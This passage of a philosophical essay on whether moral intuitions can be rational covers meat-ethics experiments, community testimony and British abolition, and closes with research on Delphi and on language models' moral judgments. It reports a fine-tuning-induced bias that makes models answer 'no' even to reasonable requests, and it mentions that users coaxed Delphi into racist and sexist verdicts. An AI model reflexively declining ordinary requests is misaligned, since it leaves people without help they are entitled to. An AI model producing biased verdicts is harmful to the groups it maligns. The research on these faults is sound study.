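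All the instructors who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and some of the students had watched the film, so something other than the argument may have persuaded them. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the experiment with 730 students. This time most of the instructors ate meat, and only half of the discussion groups saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no clear difference to this. The table shows the percentage of purchases that contained meat, counting only purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks.

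| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lesson on meat | 52 | 45 |
| First experiment, lesson on charity | 52 | 52 |
| Second experiment, lesson on meat with film | 51 | 37 |
| Second experiment, lesson on meat without film | 50 | 47 |
| Second experiment, students who took no lesson | 52 | 53 |

The small fall among students who did not see the film could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the lesson, so they could easily have missed a real effect. When they counted all purchases, including snacks, the share with meat fell from 30 to 25 per cent among students who did not see the film, which was only just statistically significant. Students whose instructors ate meat cut down on meat about as much as those whose instructors were vegetarians.

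These results count against the view that moral arguments never change anything, but they do not show that the students were persuaded because the argument was good. After the first experiment, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he thought social influence had probably mattered most, because meeting vegetarians can make it seem easier or more normal to give up meat. He thought argument had mattered least, though Cokelet and Singer gave it more credit. The second experiment makes it less likely that the students were following their instructors' example, but they could still have influenced one another. A better test would have the same instructors teach a good argument to some groups and an equally moving but bad one to others.

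It is also unclear how much the change in students' opinions affected what they ate. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat afterwards was only −0.13. In the second, meat made up 20 per cent of purchases by students who held this view and 26 per cent of purchases by the rest. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not measure intuitions. Some students may have come to feel uneasy at the sight of a hamburger, while others may have agreed with Rachels but wanted one as much as before.

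The charity lesson shows that an argument can also fail. Students read an article in which Singer says it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of saving lives. Afterwards, they were less inclined than the other group to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Some may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

Most attempts to get people to eat less meat have had little success. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, found that even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate. These findings are a problem for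 anyone who hopes to change behaviour by argument. But a student can be right to think that she should not eat a hamburger and still eat it, so the findings matter less to the question of whether judgments can be rational.

### Levy's objection

Even if reasoning shapes intuitions, other intuitions may guide that reasoning. In *The wisdom of the pack*, Levy accepts that people can bring their automatic judgments into line with their reflective judgments, but points out that Haidt's doubts apply equally to the reflective ones. A man may train himself to stop stereotyping women because he thinks stereotyping is unfair. If he thinks so only because of another gut reaction, he has changed one intuition to fit another, and it isn't obvious that this makes either of them rational.

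The objection applies to Marta as well. Her colleague's argument convinced her because she thought of the quiet man in the accounts department and felt it would be cruel to humiliate him. Haidt would say that the colleague triggered a new intuition, which overrode the old one.

Fine could reply that the argument did more than this. It gave Marta a factual claim she could check, that people who stammer may stop speaking up if others laugh at them. It also showed her that she could not consistently keep laughing at her uncle's jokes while thinking it cruel to humiliate people for something they can't help. People can notice such conflicts by reasoning, even if they did not reach all their beliefs that way.

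But consistency alone did not determine which reaction Marta should give up. She could instead have decided that the quiet man should learn to take a joke. Her choice was better only if her concern about humiliating him was a response to a good reason and her amusement was not. If we justify that concern by an earlier argument, Levy can ask what made her accept that argument. Requiring people to endorse their responses on reflection leads to the same regress, as we saw in Huck's case.

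The regress can stop at an intuition that nobody reasoned their way to, if that intuition responds to reasons in some other way. Huck's reluctance to betray Jim seems to have been like this, and perhaps Marta's concern for her colleague was too. If so, past reasoning can pass rationality from one judgment to another, as a proof passes support from its premises to its conclusion, but it cannot be the source of all rationality. Levy responds to the regress differently, by looking for the source of rationality in the arguments of a whole community.

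### Good intuitions without past deliberation

If the regress stops at such intuitions, people should be able to have good moral intuitions without having deliberated at all. Ferrin (2016), in *Intelligent Automaticity in Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, argues that they can. In her example, Shardae asks her grandparents whether the war in Afghanistan is morally justified. Her grandfather, Steve, thinks for a moment and says no. He mentions the lives lost, the resources spent and the loss of security at home, and explains that people should try to minimise harm. Her grandmother, Debbie, says no at once. When Shardae asks why, Debbie replies, "It's just wrong. Isn't it obvious?"

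Many people would think Steve's judgment is better. One could defend Debbie by supposing that she thought hard about war when she was young and has since forgotten her reasons. But Ferrin does not want to rely on this. She thinks people can acquire values without noticing, and that these values can guide their judgments without deliberation. Debbie might have learned to care about the victims of war from seeing her neighbours grieve for a son who was killed, and never have put this into words.

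Sauer can accept this as long as he does not claim that all good intuitions come from reasoning. The defence lawyer's unease about the jury also came from experience rather than argument, and nobody would call it irrational for that reason. But people also acquire bad values without noticing. If Debbie learned from her neighbours to care about the victims of war, she may also have learned from them to care less about those who live far away.

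Shardae could test Debbie's intuition by asking her about other wars. If Debbie condemned a brief intervention to stop a massacre as quickly as she condemned a long and futile war, she might be reacting to the word "war". If she hesitated over the intervention, her intuition would seem to respond to what each war does to people. Shardae could ask Steve the same questions, since he might have picked up his reasons from a newspaper and never thought about them. But Steve has an advantage over Debbie because he gives reasons, so Shardae can tell him if one is wrong.

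### Training in the wrong direction

Education can also make people worse. Monteith's model explains how guilt helps people live up to their standards, but guilt would work the same way if the standards were bad. Huck feels guilty about helping Jim. If he had kept thinking about it and practised enough, he might have learned to hesitate whenever he felt sorry for a runaway slave, and eventually to feel no sympathy.

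Fine describes a study of dieters that shows the process depends little on whether the goal is good. Among people who cared about their weight and were good at resisting food, words such as "cake" and "chocolate" automatically brought dieting to mind. This may help someone whose doctor has told him to lose weight, but a dangerously thin person could train herself in the same way.

Sauer's theory allows for educated intuitions to be wrong. If a judgment inherits its rationality from earlier reasoning, it also inherits the faults of that reasoning. Someone who thought carefully but had false information might acquire an intuition that is subjectively but not objectively rational. Someone who thought carelessly, or looked only for arguments that suited him, might acquire one that isn't rational in either sense.

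The psychologist Darcia Narvaez has studied how people could educate their intuitions well. In *Expert moral intuition and its development*, Lacewing compares her work with Haidt's. Narvaez and Haidt both regard virtue as a kind of expertise, and virtuous people as having a trained sensitivity to moral situations, much as a practised cook can smell that the onions are about to burn. Narvaez points out that people can train this sensitivity on purpose, by seeking out situations that will change how they react, imagining another person's point of view, or using methods such as mindfulness training and psychotherapy.

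Haidt recommends such methods but draws the opposite conclusion from them. He thinks people would not need these indirect methods if reasoning had much power over intuition. Suppose a man decides that his distrust of homeless people is unfair. Telling himself so doesn't stop the feeling, so he volunteers at a shelter every Friday until it fades. Haidt could say that the people the man met there changed his intuition, and Narvaez could say that he met them only because he had reasoned that he should. Both would be right, but Narvaez's point matters more to whether the man's new intuition is rational, because he went to the shelter for a good reason and what he learned there was relevant to whether homeless people deserve his distrust.

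The comparison with expertise has limits. Because of the calibration problem, nobody can check a moral intuition as quickly and directly as a cook can check whether she was right about the onions. People also tend to practise judging in ways that confirm what they already think. Lacewing cites evidence that intelligence does not protect people from biased reasoning, that training in critical thinking does not reliably carry over to everyday life, and that philosophers are extremely unusual in looking for reasons on both sides without being asked. Most people need somebody else to point out the flaws in their habits, as Marta needed her colleague.

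## Table manners and the abolition of slavery: intuitions taken over from a community

Marta's colleague may not have thought of her argument herself. Perhaps she read it in a newspaper, and the journalist had heard it from people who stammer. Levy thinks we should look for the rationality of moral judgments in exchanges like these. He suggests that a community produces moral knowledge together, through debate among many people, and that individuals then acquire it by testimony, which means learning something from what others say. A man who has barely thought about slavery may feel at once that it is wrong. If Levy is right, this judgment can be rational because other people did the thinking and the man grew up with the result.

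### How a community can think for its members

Levy's proposal fits Haidt's model well, since Haidt thinks reasoning influences moral judgment mainly when it passes from one person to another. But Haidt describes people winning others over by triggering new intuitions in them, whereas Levy thinks people can also pass on knowledge.

Levine, in *how intuitions relate to reasons*, describes a woman who hears about a new federal programme and immediately dislikes it, without considering any reasons. But as a child she probably heard a parent complain about the government, and speeches and articles later reinforced the attitude. Even if she once had an unpleasant meeting with an official, she interpreted it using ideas she had learned from other people, such as "bureaucrat". Levine allows that the woman's attitude may be mere prejudice, but other people's reasons still came before her intuition.

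Reasons people give after making a judgment matter too. If someone asks this woman why she dislikes the programme, she may say that taxes are already too high. This reason did not cause her judgment, but if her son hears it, it becomes part of the upbringing that shapes his intuitions.

Haidt could reply that people still reason far less often than they judge by intuition. Minozzi and Neblo (2015), in *Thrasymachus’s Blush*, think frequency is the wrong measure of how much reasoning matters. They compare reason and intuition to a ship's captain and helmsman. The helmsman may turn the wheel all day after a single order from the captain, but the order determines where the ship goes. They also mention the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who expects people to handle most everyday dealings through settled assumptions and trained feelings. On his view, people need to reason explicitly only when these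 fail or somebody challenges them. Until then, they presume that their assumptions have some connection with reason, however remote. That presumption may be false, so Habermas explains how a rational community could rely mostly on intuition, but he does not show that any real community is rational.

Levy's objection to Fine also applies to his own view. If one person's reasoning rests on gut reactions, a debate among a thousand people may only be a thousand gut reactions. The best reply comes from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, whom Levine quotes. They argue that people use reason mainly to justify themselves to others and to evaluate the reasons others give, and Levine thinks people are fairly good at the second task. Someone intent on defending her own verdict is a poor judge of it, but her opponent has a motive to find the flaws. If somebody disagrees, the bias that distorts private reasoning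 may therefore do less harm in a debate.

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published a calculation that shows why disagreement matters. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time, and with 101 such people it is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if 100 of them copy the other one, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. If they share a bias that gives each of them only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of the 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

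A community can also know things that none of its members could justify. Levy and Alfano, in *Knowledge From Vice*, give the example of cassava, a root that contains poison. The Tukanoans of South America scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Only some people who eat badly prepared cassava fall ill, and only after a long time, so no individual could easily discover what each step is for. Children learn the whole routine by copying it. Traders took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the routine, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some areas.

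A cook who follows this routine without understanding it is acting sensibly, and perhaps people who follow their community's moral intuitions are too. But the Tukanoans' ancestors eventually learned of their mistakes because people fell ill. In morality, the nearest equivalent to illness is a complaint from someone a practice hurts, and a community can ignore such complaints for centuries.

### What moral arguments start from

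Debate cannot produce moral knowledge unless people already agree about something. If Marta had seen nothing bad about humiliation, her colleague's argument would not have convinced her. Several philosophers think that shared human needs, feelings and practices make such arguments possible.

P. F. Strawson described part of this background in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses to the good or ill will that people show each other, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. If somebody treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment passes a version of the variation test, because it usually fades when people learn that the man slipped or was pushed. Strawson thought that people could criticise and correct particular reactions,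 but that the general tendency to have them comes with living in human society and neither needs nor allows a justification from outside.

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell explains how upbringing builds on what people are born with. He borrows Aristotle's idea of second nature, the habits of thought and action that people acquire through education and that become natural to them. For example, a small boy who grabs his sister's toy learns to see her tears as a reason to give it back. Later he sees that he should, without inferring it from a principle. McDowell thinks such an upbringing can teach people to see reasons that were there all along. They can also criticise what they learned, but only one part at a time while relying on the rest, much as sailors repair a ship at sea.

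This lets Levy end the regress in a reaction such as resentment at contempt. Such a background also bears on Haidt and Björklund's claim that moral facts hold only relative to a community. *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy* quotes them as calling moral truths "anthropocentric", meaning that these truths depend on what human beings are like. If so, the relevant community for some of these truths might be the whole of humanity, since hardly anyone is indifferent to being whipped, even if people from different countries disagree about how to eat.

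The shared background alone does not settle much, however. Slaveholders resented contempt as much as anyone else, yet they treated other people with contempt. Human beings also seem to share a tendency to favour their own group and to be shocked by unfamiliar habits.

### The princess and her fork

Sauer begins his thesis with an example of such a shock, taken from the sociologist Norbert Elias. In the eleventh century, the Doge of Venice married a Greek princess who ate with a small, two-pronged golden fork. Forks were unknown in Venice, and hers caused a scandal. She died of a horrible disease soon afterwards, and the Venetians concluded that God had punished her for her sinful delicacy.

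Today a guest who refuses to use a fork may not be invited back. People have also stopped eating from the same bowl and spitting under the table. Elias argued that people's feelings about the old habits changed before the habits did, and that rational insight had nothing to do with it. People who objected to the old habits said that they were not "polite" or "courteous", at a time when nobody knew about germs. Reasons of hygiene came later, as a justification for what people already felt. If Elias is right, a whole society went through the process that Haidt describes in individuals.

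One could doubt part of this history, because the interviews about Julie and Mark showed that people's stated reasons are poor evidence of what moves them, and a person can notice that illness spreads among those who share a cup without knowing about germs. But a concern about illness would not explain the scandal over the princess's fork, which endangered nobody.

Suppose Elias is right, and a woman today feels revolted when her host passes round a communal spoon. Her revulsion matches a good reason, because the spoon can spread disease. But if she inherited the feeling from people who cared only about courtesy, it matches that reason by luck, as Ben's verdict on the congressman did. She can test whether her revulsion now responds to the risk of disease by imagining that the host boils the spoon before each guest uses it. If she would still be revolted, hygiene has little to do with it.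 If her revulsion would fade, it has become a response to the risk, even if it began as a matter of courtesy.

Sauer admits that table manners may not be a moral matter. A community's customs can also create new reasons for acting. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, points out that somebody who wears black to a funeral can justify it by saying that people there accept it. The woman with the fork can say the same. But a gang member who kills for fun cannot justify it by saying that the rest of the gang approves. An intuition about slavery therefore needs better support than an intuition about table manners.

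### How Britain turned against slavery

For a long time, according to the Open University, moral and political philosophers mostly took slavery for granted, despite a few early critics such as Jean Bodin in the 1570s. John Woolman and his fellow Quakers were the first to make an organised and principled case against it in Britain. In 1787 campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Within a few years, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), Britain was full of pamphlets, poems and sermons about the horrors of the trade, petitions flooded Parliament, and people across social and religious divides refused to buy slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution held the campaign back, but Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

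In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson says that argument alone did less to change people's minds than philosophers might expect. One of her examples is Condorcet, who accepted that slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it over several decades. He demanded immediate equality for women, whose rights he also thought were being violated. According to Tam's summary of Anderson's work, he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. He reasoned well about the principle, then put off applying it on the basis of facts he had invented. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, made a similar exception. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* quotes him as writing in 1807 that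 the slaves were not yet capable of enjoying freedom.

Opponents of slavery found it no easier to argue with its defenders. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, Ryrie (2015) says that as some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully, others defended it more idealistically. American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were better off than poor workers in the North. Anderson thinks the best answer to this claim came from the slaves' actions. They kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not move south in large numbers to become slaves. She counts these escapes as part of moral inquiry, along with petitions, boycotts and acts of resistance such as breaking tools.

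Some of this was ordinary evidence, since the escapes refuted a claim about how slaves felt. Anderson also thinks protest bears on morality directly. She holds that moral principles are those everybody could accept together, so when hundreds of thousands of people refuse a rule, that is strong evidence against it. Condorcet's calculation is a reason for some caution, because people who signed a petition after reading the same pamphlet did not judge independently. The slaves' refusal is stronger evidence, since they knew from experience what they were refusing.

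Protest can also work through pressure alone. A grocer who stops selling sugar from slave plantations because he is losing customers has not learned that slavery is wrong. Anderson answers that powerful people often ignore criticism until they can no longer carry on as usual, so pressure may get them to listen. That is plausible, but what they then hear may still be false. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she accepts that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive.

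People learned other things only by living without slavery. After emancipation, many white abolitionists thought freed people were lazy because they would not work long hours on plantations. Tam, again following Anderson, explains that the freed people preferred to grow their own food, recover from their injuries and spend time with their families. They wanted to be their own bosses, an ideal that white people praised in themselves. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and concludes that freed people in all three won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for on moral grounds.

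### Did the British learn anything?

Tam doubts that Anderson's account fits the British campaign. Most of those who signed petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano, Ottobah Cugoano and other former slaves campaigned as the Sons of Africa, but they were a small minority. Tam also argues that the British public had long known that slavery was evil, but put up with it because they associated national honour with prosperity and free trade. On her account, the abolitionists succeeded by speaking as Britons to Britons. They presented the planters as virtual foreigners and emphasised a court ruling by Lord Mansfield, which the public took to mean that slavery was alien to English law.

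If Tam is right, the campaign changed what people did more than what they thought, and we can learn less from it about moral intuitions than Anderson supposes. She makes a good case that honour mattered, but a weaker one that the public already knew slavery was unjust. She herself quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that the whole nation had once agreed that Africans could be property, and that even the enemies of arbitrary power had never questioned its justice. People who had never questioned whether slavery was just could hardly have known that it was unjust, though some may have felt uneasy.

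The appeal to honour also contained an argument. Both sides said they were defending British freedom, by which the planters meant the freedom to trade and the abolitionists meant freedom from another person's unchecked power. Anyone who prized the second kind of freedom and accepted slavery was being inconsistent, as Marta was when she laughed at her uncle. Patriotism may have made Britons pay attention to this argument, but the argument still gave them a good reason to oppose slavery. Those who opposed it only to protect Britain's reputation were like Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because it is good for business.

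In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown connects the timing of the abolition campaign with the American Revolution and its aftermath. He also argues, as 80,000 Hours reports, that abolition was not inevitable, since a lasting moral campaign against slavery began only once in history. A community can therefore stay wrong for thousands of years, so the fact that hardly anyone questions an intuition is weak evidence that it is right. The conclusion that slavery is wrong is no less justified because people might never have reached it, just as a neighbour's evidence about a burglary is no worse because she only happened to be out with her dog.

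### Which communities can pass on rational intuitions?

People learned to accept slavery the same way their descendants learned to reject it. Huck absorbed his conscience from the people around him in Missouri as easily as a child today absorbs the opposite view. Greene's point about bad training therefore applies to whole societies. An intuition is not rational just because a community handed it down, since, like Marta's habit, it inherits the faults of whatever produced it.

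The two cases differ in how each community arrived at its view. By the 1830s, British opponents of slavery had answered decades of objections from people with strong motives to find a mistake. In Missouri, a boy would rarely have heard anyone question slavery. So a community needs, among other things, to be open to challenge, meaning that people can ask for reasons and a custom loses some support when the answer is bad. Nobody in Venice seems to have challenged the objection to the fork in this way.

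Open debate is not enough if everyone in it has the same blind spot. Condorcet was brilliant and argued freely with other brilliant men, but none of them had ever been a slave. If they all underestimated slaves in the same way, then by his own calculation, adding more of them would have made the majority more likely to be wrong. The people a practice affects can supply what such a debate lacks. Babies and animals cannot speak for themselves, but others can find out how they fare, as Rachels did when he described factory farms.

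A community must also be able to correct itself after it has acted. White abolitionists rightly believed that slavery should end, but they misjudged what freed people would do with their freedom, and they could only discover their error once the slaves were free. If they had treated their first opinion as final, they would have passed on the error along with the insight.

Few communities do well on all of this, and a community may do much better on one subject than another. Someone in Scotland who condemns slavery has inherited the result of a long argument. If she also condemns Julie and Mark, that verdict gains little from other people's thinking, since her Parliament dismissed the petition about incest in under a minute. Her verdict may still respond to a danger she senses.

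If externalists are right, she does not need to know any of this history for her intuition about slavery to be rational. An internalist will want her to have some reason to trust her community. She may have one if she has noticed that people around her change their minds when someone raises a good objection.

### Deferring to one's own side

Levy has since defended a much more permissive view in *Bad Beliefs* (2022), which Simpson and Handfield examine in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025). He argues that it is rational to defer without question to the people one's group regards as authorities, even when a preacher says the earth is a few thousand years old. He reasons that humans owe their success to copying what others know, as the Tukanoans do, and that individuals who try to check everything usually do worse. If the preacher is wrong, Levy thinks we should improve the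 information that reaches the believer and stop calling him irrational.

Simpson and Handfield agree with Levy about improving the information, but they think he makes it too easy to be rational. The believer knows that many other people reject his view, so he needs some reason to trust his own side more than theirs. Levy gives the example of nineteenth-century explorers who ignored what indigenous people told them about food, although it could have saved their lives. He blames them for not deferring. Simpson and Handfield reply that the explorers deferred constantly, for instance to what others had taught them about navigation, and that their mistake was refusing to learn from outsiders.

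Levy replies to such worries that people should respect the limits of their own judgment. A student can easily identify the professors, but she can't tell which of them are right. However, a boy in Huck's town could identify the minister and the judge just as easily, and both would have told him that slavery was lawful and right. Simpson and Handfield also point out that somebody has to question the authorities for the information to improve. If the Quakers had deferred to respectable opinion, later generations would not have inherited a debate about slavery.

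One way to save part of Levy's view is to say that the boy's judgment is subjectively rational, because he responds properly to evidence from people he has reason to trust, but not objectively rational, because what they tell him is wrong. Whether it is even subjectively rational depends on what else he knows. Jim was on Huck's raft, risking his life to escape treatment that respectable people called right. That gave Huck evidence from outside his own community, but he never thought of using it.

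Levy (2023) puts the point more moderately in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, saying that good thinking consists in thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. Responding intelligently can include asking whether one has been listening to the right people.

### Taking somebody's word for it

Even a person who relies on an excellent community may seem to lack moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair describe Karen, who judges that euthanasia is sometimes permissible solely because her partner thinks so. Even if her partner is right, philosophers whom they call pessimists see a problem, because the reason Karen believes it is not the reason it is true. She does not understand what makes some cases permissible and others not. On their view, if she acts on her belief, she will do the right thing without responding to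 what makes it right, so her act will lack full moral worth. Nobody would raise this objection to a man who believes a train leaves at noon because a clerk told him so.

This is a strong objection to Levy if growing up in a community is like hearing Karen's partner announce a verdict, but it usually involves more than that. The boy who grabbed his sister's toy was told that he should give it back, but he also saw her cry, and adults pointed to her tears. He took over their way of noticing things along with their verdict. Pessimists also argue that moral judgments require feelings, which people can hardly acquire by hearing a statement. But an upbringing can give people feelings too. Debbie, for example, may have learned to care about the victims of war from her neighbours' grief. A man who learned to hate cruelty in this way can condemn a slaveholder for being cruel, even if he could not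 explain why cruelty matters.

What others say can also be useful to someone who already has a view. If you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is £17.88, and the nine other diners all make it £17.99, you would be foolish not to check your sum. Lee and colleagues explore the view that moral testimony works only in this way, so that it can be reasonable to lose confidence in a moral judgment because others disagree but never to adopt one because others hold it. They don't commit themselves to this view, and they suspect that moral testimony may play even this part less often than other testimony does. But the view fits one use of protest well. A petition from thousands of people can give a comfortable shopkeeper reason to reconsider his opinion of slavery, even if it gives him no reason to adopt theirs.

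A further reply is that people rarely need to be able to state all their reasons themselves. Levine describes the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving and asking for reasons is "an essentially social practice". When someone makes a claim, she offers it to others to use in their reasoning and implicitly promises to give her reasons if they ask. Those who accept her claim inherit her right to make it. A nurse who has learned from her hospital's ethics committee that she must not deceive a patient can therefore refer a doubtful colleague to the committee. If the committee turns out to have had no good reason, she and everyone else who relied on it lose their right to the claim.

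This explains how Karen could be entitled to her belief, but it doesn't give her the understanding she lacks. Suppose her neighbour asks about a patient who wants to die on most days and changes his mind on others. Karen's partner has never mentioned such a case, and she can't tell from the verdict she has learned what to say about it.

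## Delphi: teaching a machine values from people's moral verdicts

Karen has learned one verdict from her partner, and she is helpless when a new case comes up. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released Delphi, a program that had learned from 1.7 million verdicts. Visitors to its website could type in almost any act, and Delphi returned a short judgment such as "it's rude" or "it's wrong". Although it had learned mostly from verdicts and not from arguments, it coped with most new cases. It also made mistakes that hardly any person would make.

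### How Delphi learned

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain how they built and tested Delphi. They collected people's moral verdicts from four existing datasets, the largest with about 1.5 million entries on everyday situations. Most of the people who supplied the verdicts were educated white Americans doing paid online work. The researchers then trained a language model, a program that had already learned the patterns of ordinary text, until its outputs resembled these verdicts. They chose a model with extra training in common sense, because moral verdicts often depend on how the world works. For example, seeing what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing something about electricity.

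Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on people's moral judgments and gave it no moral principles. They took this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that one could present many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgments. Rawls later added that ethics must "work from both ends", rather than start from judgments alone as Delphi did. Judgments would be used to correct principles and principles to correct judgments, and he called the result reflective equilibrium.

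Delphi's verdicts matched people's 92.8 per cent of the time on situations that were not in its training data. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023, reached 79.5 per cent without special training. But Delphi reached 86.9 per cent when trained on only a thousandth of the data, so most of the test cases must have been fairly easy.

Delphi's handling of context is more impressive. Its verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". The verdict changed to "it's okay" when the purpose was to save a child, and back to "it's wrong" when the purpose was to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which added details made an act better or worse. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and they also matched the size of the shift 74.5 per cent of the time.

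### Copied faults and new ones

Visitors to the website soon found cases that Delphi handled badly. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. People also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the institute added a disclaimer.

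Delphi picked up some of its faults from the people whose judgments it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, and roughly 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", it rejected only 0.2 per cent. Delphi may therefore have rejected some of the original statements because poor people often lack these rights. It also called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. That verdict would be reasonable in Ohio, and most of the people Delphi learned from were American.

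Delphi also had faults of its own. Jiang and colleagues note that a query like "performing genocide if it creates jobs" could mislead it, although hardly anyone would hesitate over the answer. Its training data presumably contained many sentences in which creating jobs was good and few in which anyone weighed jobs against genocide.

The researchers tried to improve Delphi in two ways. First, they added verdicts on questions it had got wrong, which reduced the share of rights statements it rejected from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They also built a version that splits an act into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and collects a verdict on each. It also applies ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and then chooses the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Like Rawls's method, this version uses both particular judgments and general principles, but somebody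 had to choose the rules.

### Matching people or responding to reasons

General-purpose language models have since replaced systems like Delphi, but researchers still mostly test them the same way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgments. As with Ben and his sister, a good match does not show that a model responds to reasons, so the variation test is a better guide.

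Some recent experiments come close to this. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They then reworded the dilemmas to spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family members. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

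The models' verdicts shifted even when a change to the story added no new reason. Spelling out a benefit that was already in the story adds none, and neither does mentioning the hostages' screams, so a judge who had fully understood the original story would not change her verdict in response to either. Only the change from strangers to family members arguably introduces a new reason. That change had the smallest average effect on the models but the largest on the 132 people whom Sauter and Schirmer surveyed, whose support for breaking the rule rose by about 12 points. The vivid descriptions also shifted people's support by about 10 points, so people were not ideal judges either.

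Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without changing its verdicts when people change theirs. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated only weakly or moderately with theirs (0.28 to 0.50). A small open model agreed on only 35 per cent, yet its shifts were closer to people's for two of the three kinds of change. These figures are rough because the comparison used only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that matching people's verdicts is different from matching how those verdicts shift.

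Models can also react to plainly irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' verdicts, much as the word "often" led people to condemn Dan. Models can also make the opposite mistake and miss a relevant reason because the wording is polite. In an example from *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion to donate a boat "for them to go home", although both express hostility to immigrants.

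*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people, including a representative sample of 285 Americans who judged 22 dilemmas. People tend to prefer doing nothing to acting, even when the results are the same, and the models had this bias more strongly. Most models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call.

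These biases may not come from the human verdicts in a model's training data. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that a version of the model Llama 3.1 showed both biases after its developer had trained it further for use as a chatbot. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, a model researchers had trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. So a company could start with good verdicts and still introduce a bias while trying to make its chatbot behave well.

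### Can a model show its reasons?

Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can also examine the reasons in it. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or to weigh one consideration against another. The score does not depend on the verdict. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, the arguments on each side scored about the same.

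Across 14 models from 2025, the written reasoning met on average 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those for weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives slightly lower averages than its table of results.) Models that did well on mathematics or programming tests did not reliably do well on these criteria.

These scores may underestimate what the models can do. In several model families, the largest model scored lower than a smaller one. *MoReBench* suggests that larger models may carry out some steps without writing them down, just as the students who condemned Julie and Mark may have had unstated reasons. The scores could also be too high, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of that reasoning. When Sauter and Schirmer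 turned on the models' reasoning features, the results hardly changed. This fits Haidt's account of moral judgment, but it does not prove that the models' reasoning was post hoc.

The evidence suggests that language models respond to some moral reasons but also to many things that aren't reasons. Most of the models studied came out in 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026. Even a model that matched people's moral verdicts perfectly would be only as good as those verdicts.

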